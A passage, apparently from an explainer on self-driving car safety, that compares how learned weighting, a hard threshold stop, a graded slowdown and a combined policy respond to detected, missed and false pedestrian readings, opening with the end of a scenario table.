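| Person whom the detector misses | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Poster at a bus shelter, nobody there | 0.8 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow, nobody there | 0.2 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 13.4 |

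Learned weighting makes the fewest false stops here, because it uses clues that *p* leaves out. It is also the only policy that stops for the hidden child. Its typical error is to drive at a clearly detected person because other inputs outweigh the detection. The clue that lets it correctly ignore the poster could also cause this error. If a real person stood motionless in the road beside the shelter, with *p* at 0.95, the score would fall from 0.8 to −1.2 and the car would drive on.

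The hard stop never ignores a clearly detected person, but it ignores a person whose *p* is just below the threshold and brings the car to a full stop for a false detection just above it. The detector is least certain in these cases, so a small change in *p* has the largest effect where *p* is least reliable.

With the graded response, the car makes many small errors instead. It slows for the shadow, and would slow for most other weak readings during the day. But it also reaches the person in dark clothes with less than half the energy it would otherwise have, and the lower speed gives the detector more time to produce a stronger reading. For a weak signal, that is usually a good trade if the car slows gently enough for the driver behind.

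A designer can also calculate all three policies and apply the hardest braking. The car then stops for the clearly visible person in both cases and for the hidden child, and it slows for the person in dark clothes, but it still hits the person the detector missed. It also stops for the poster and slows for the shadow, because this method combines the false stops of all three policies.
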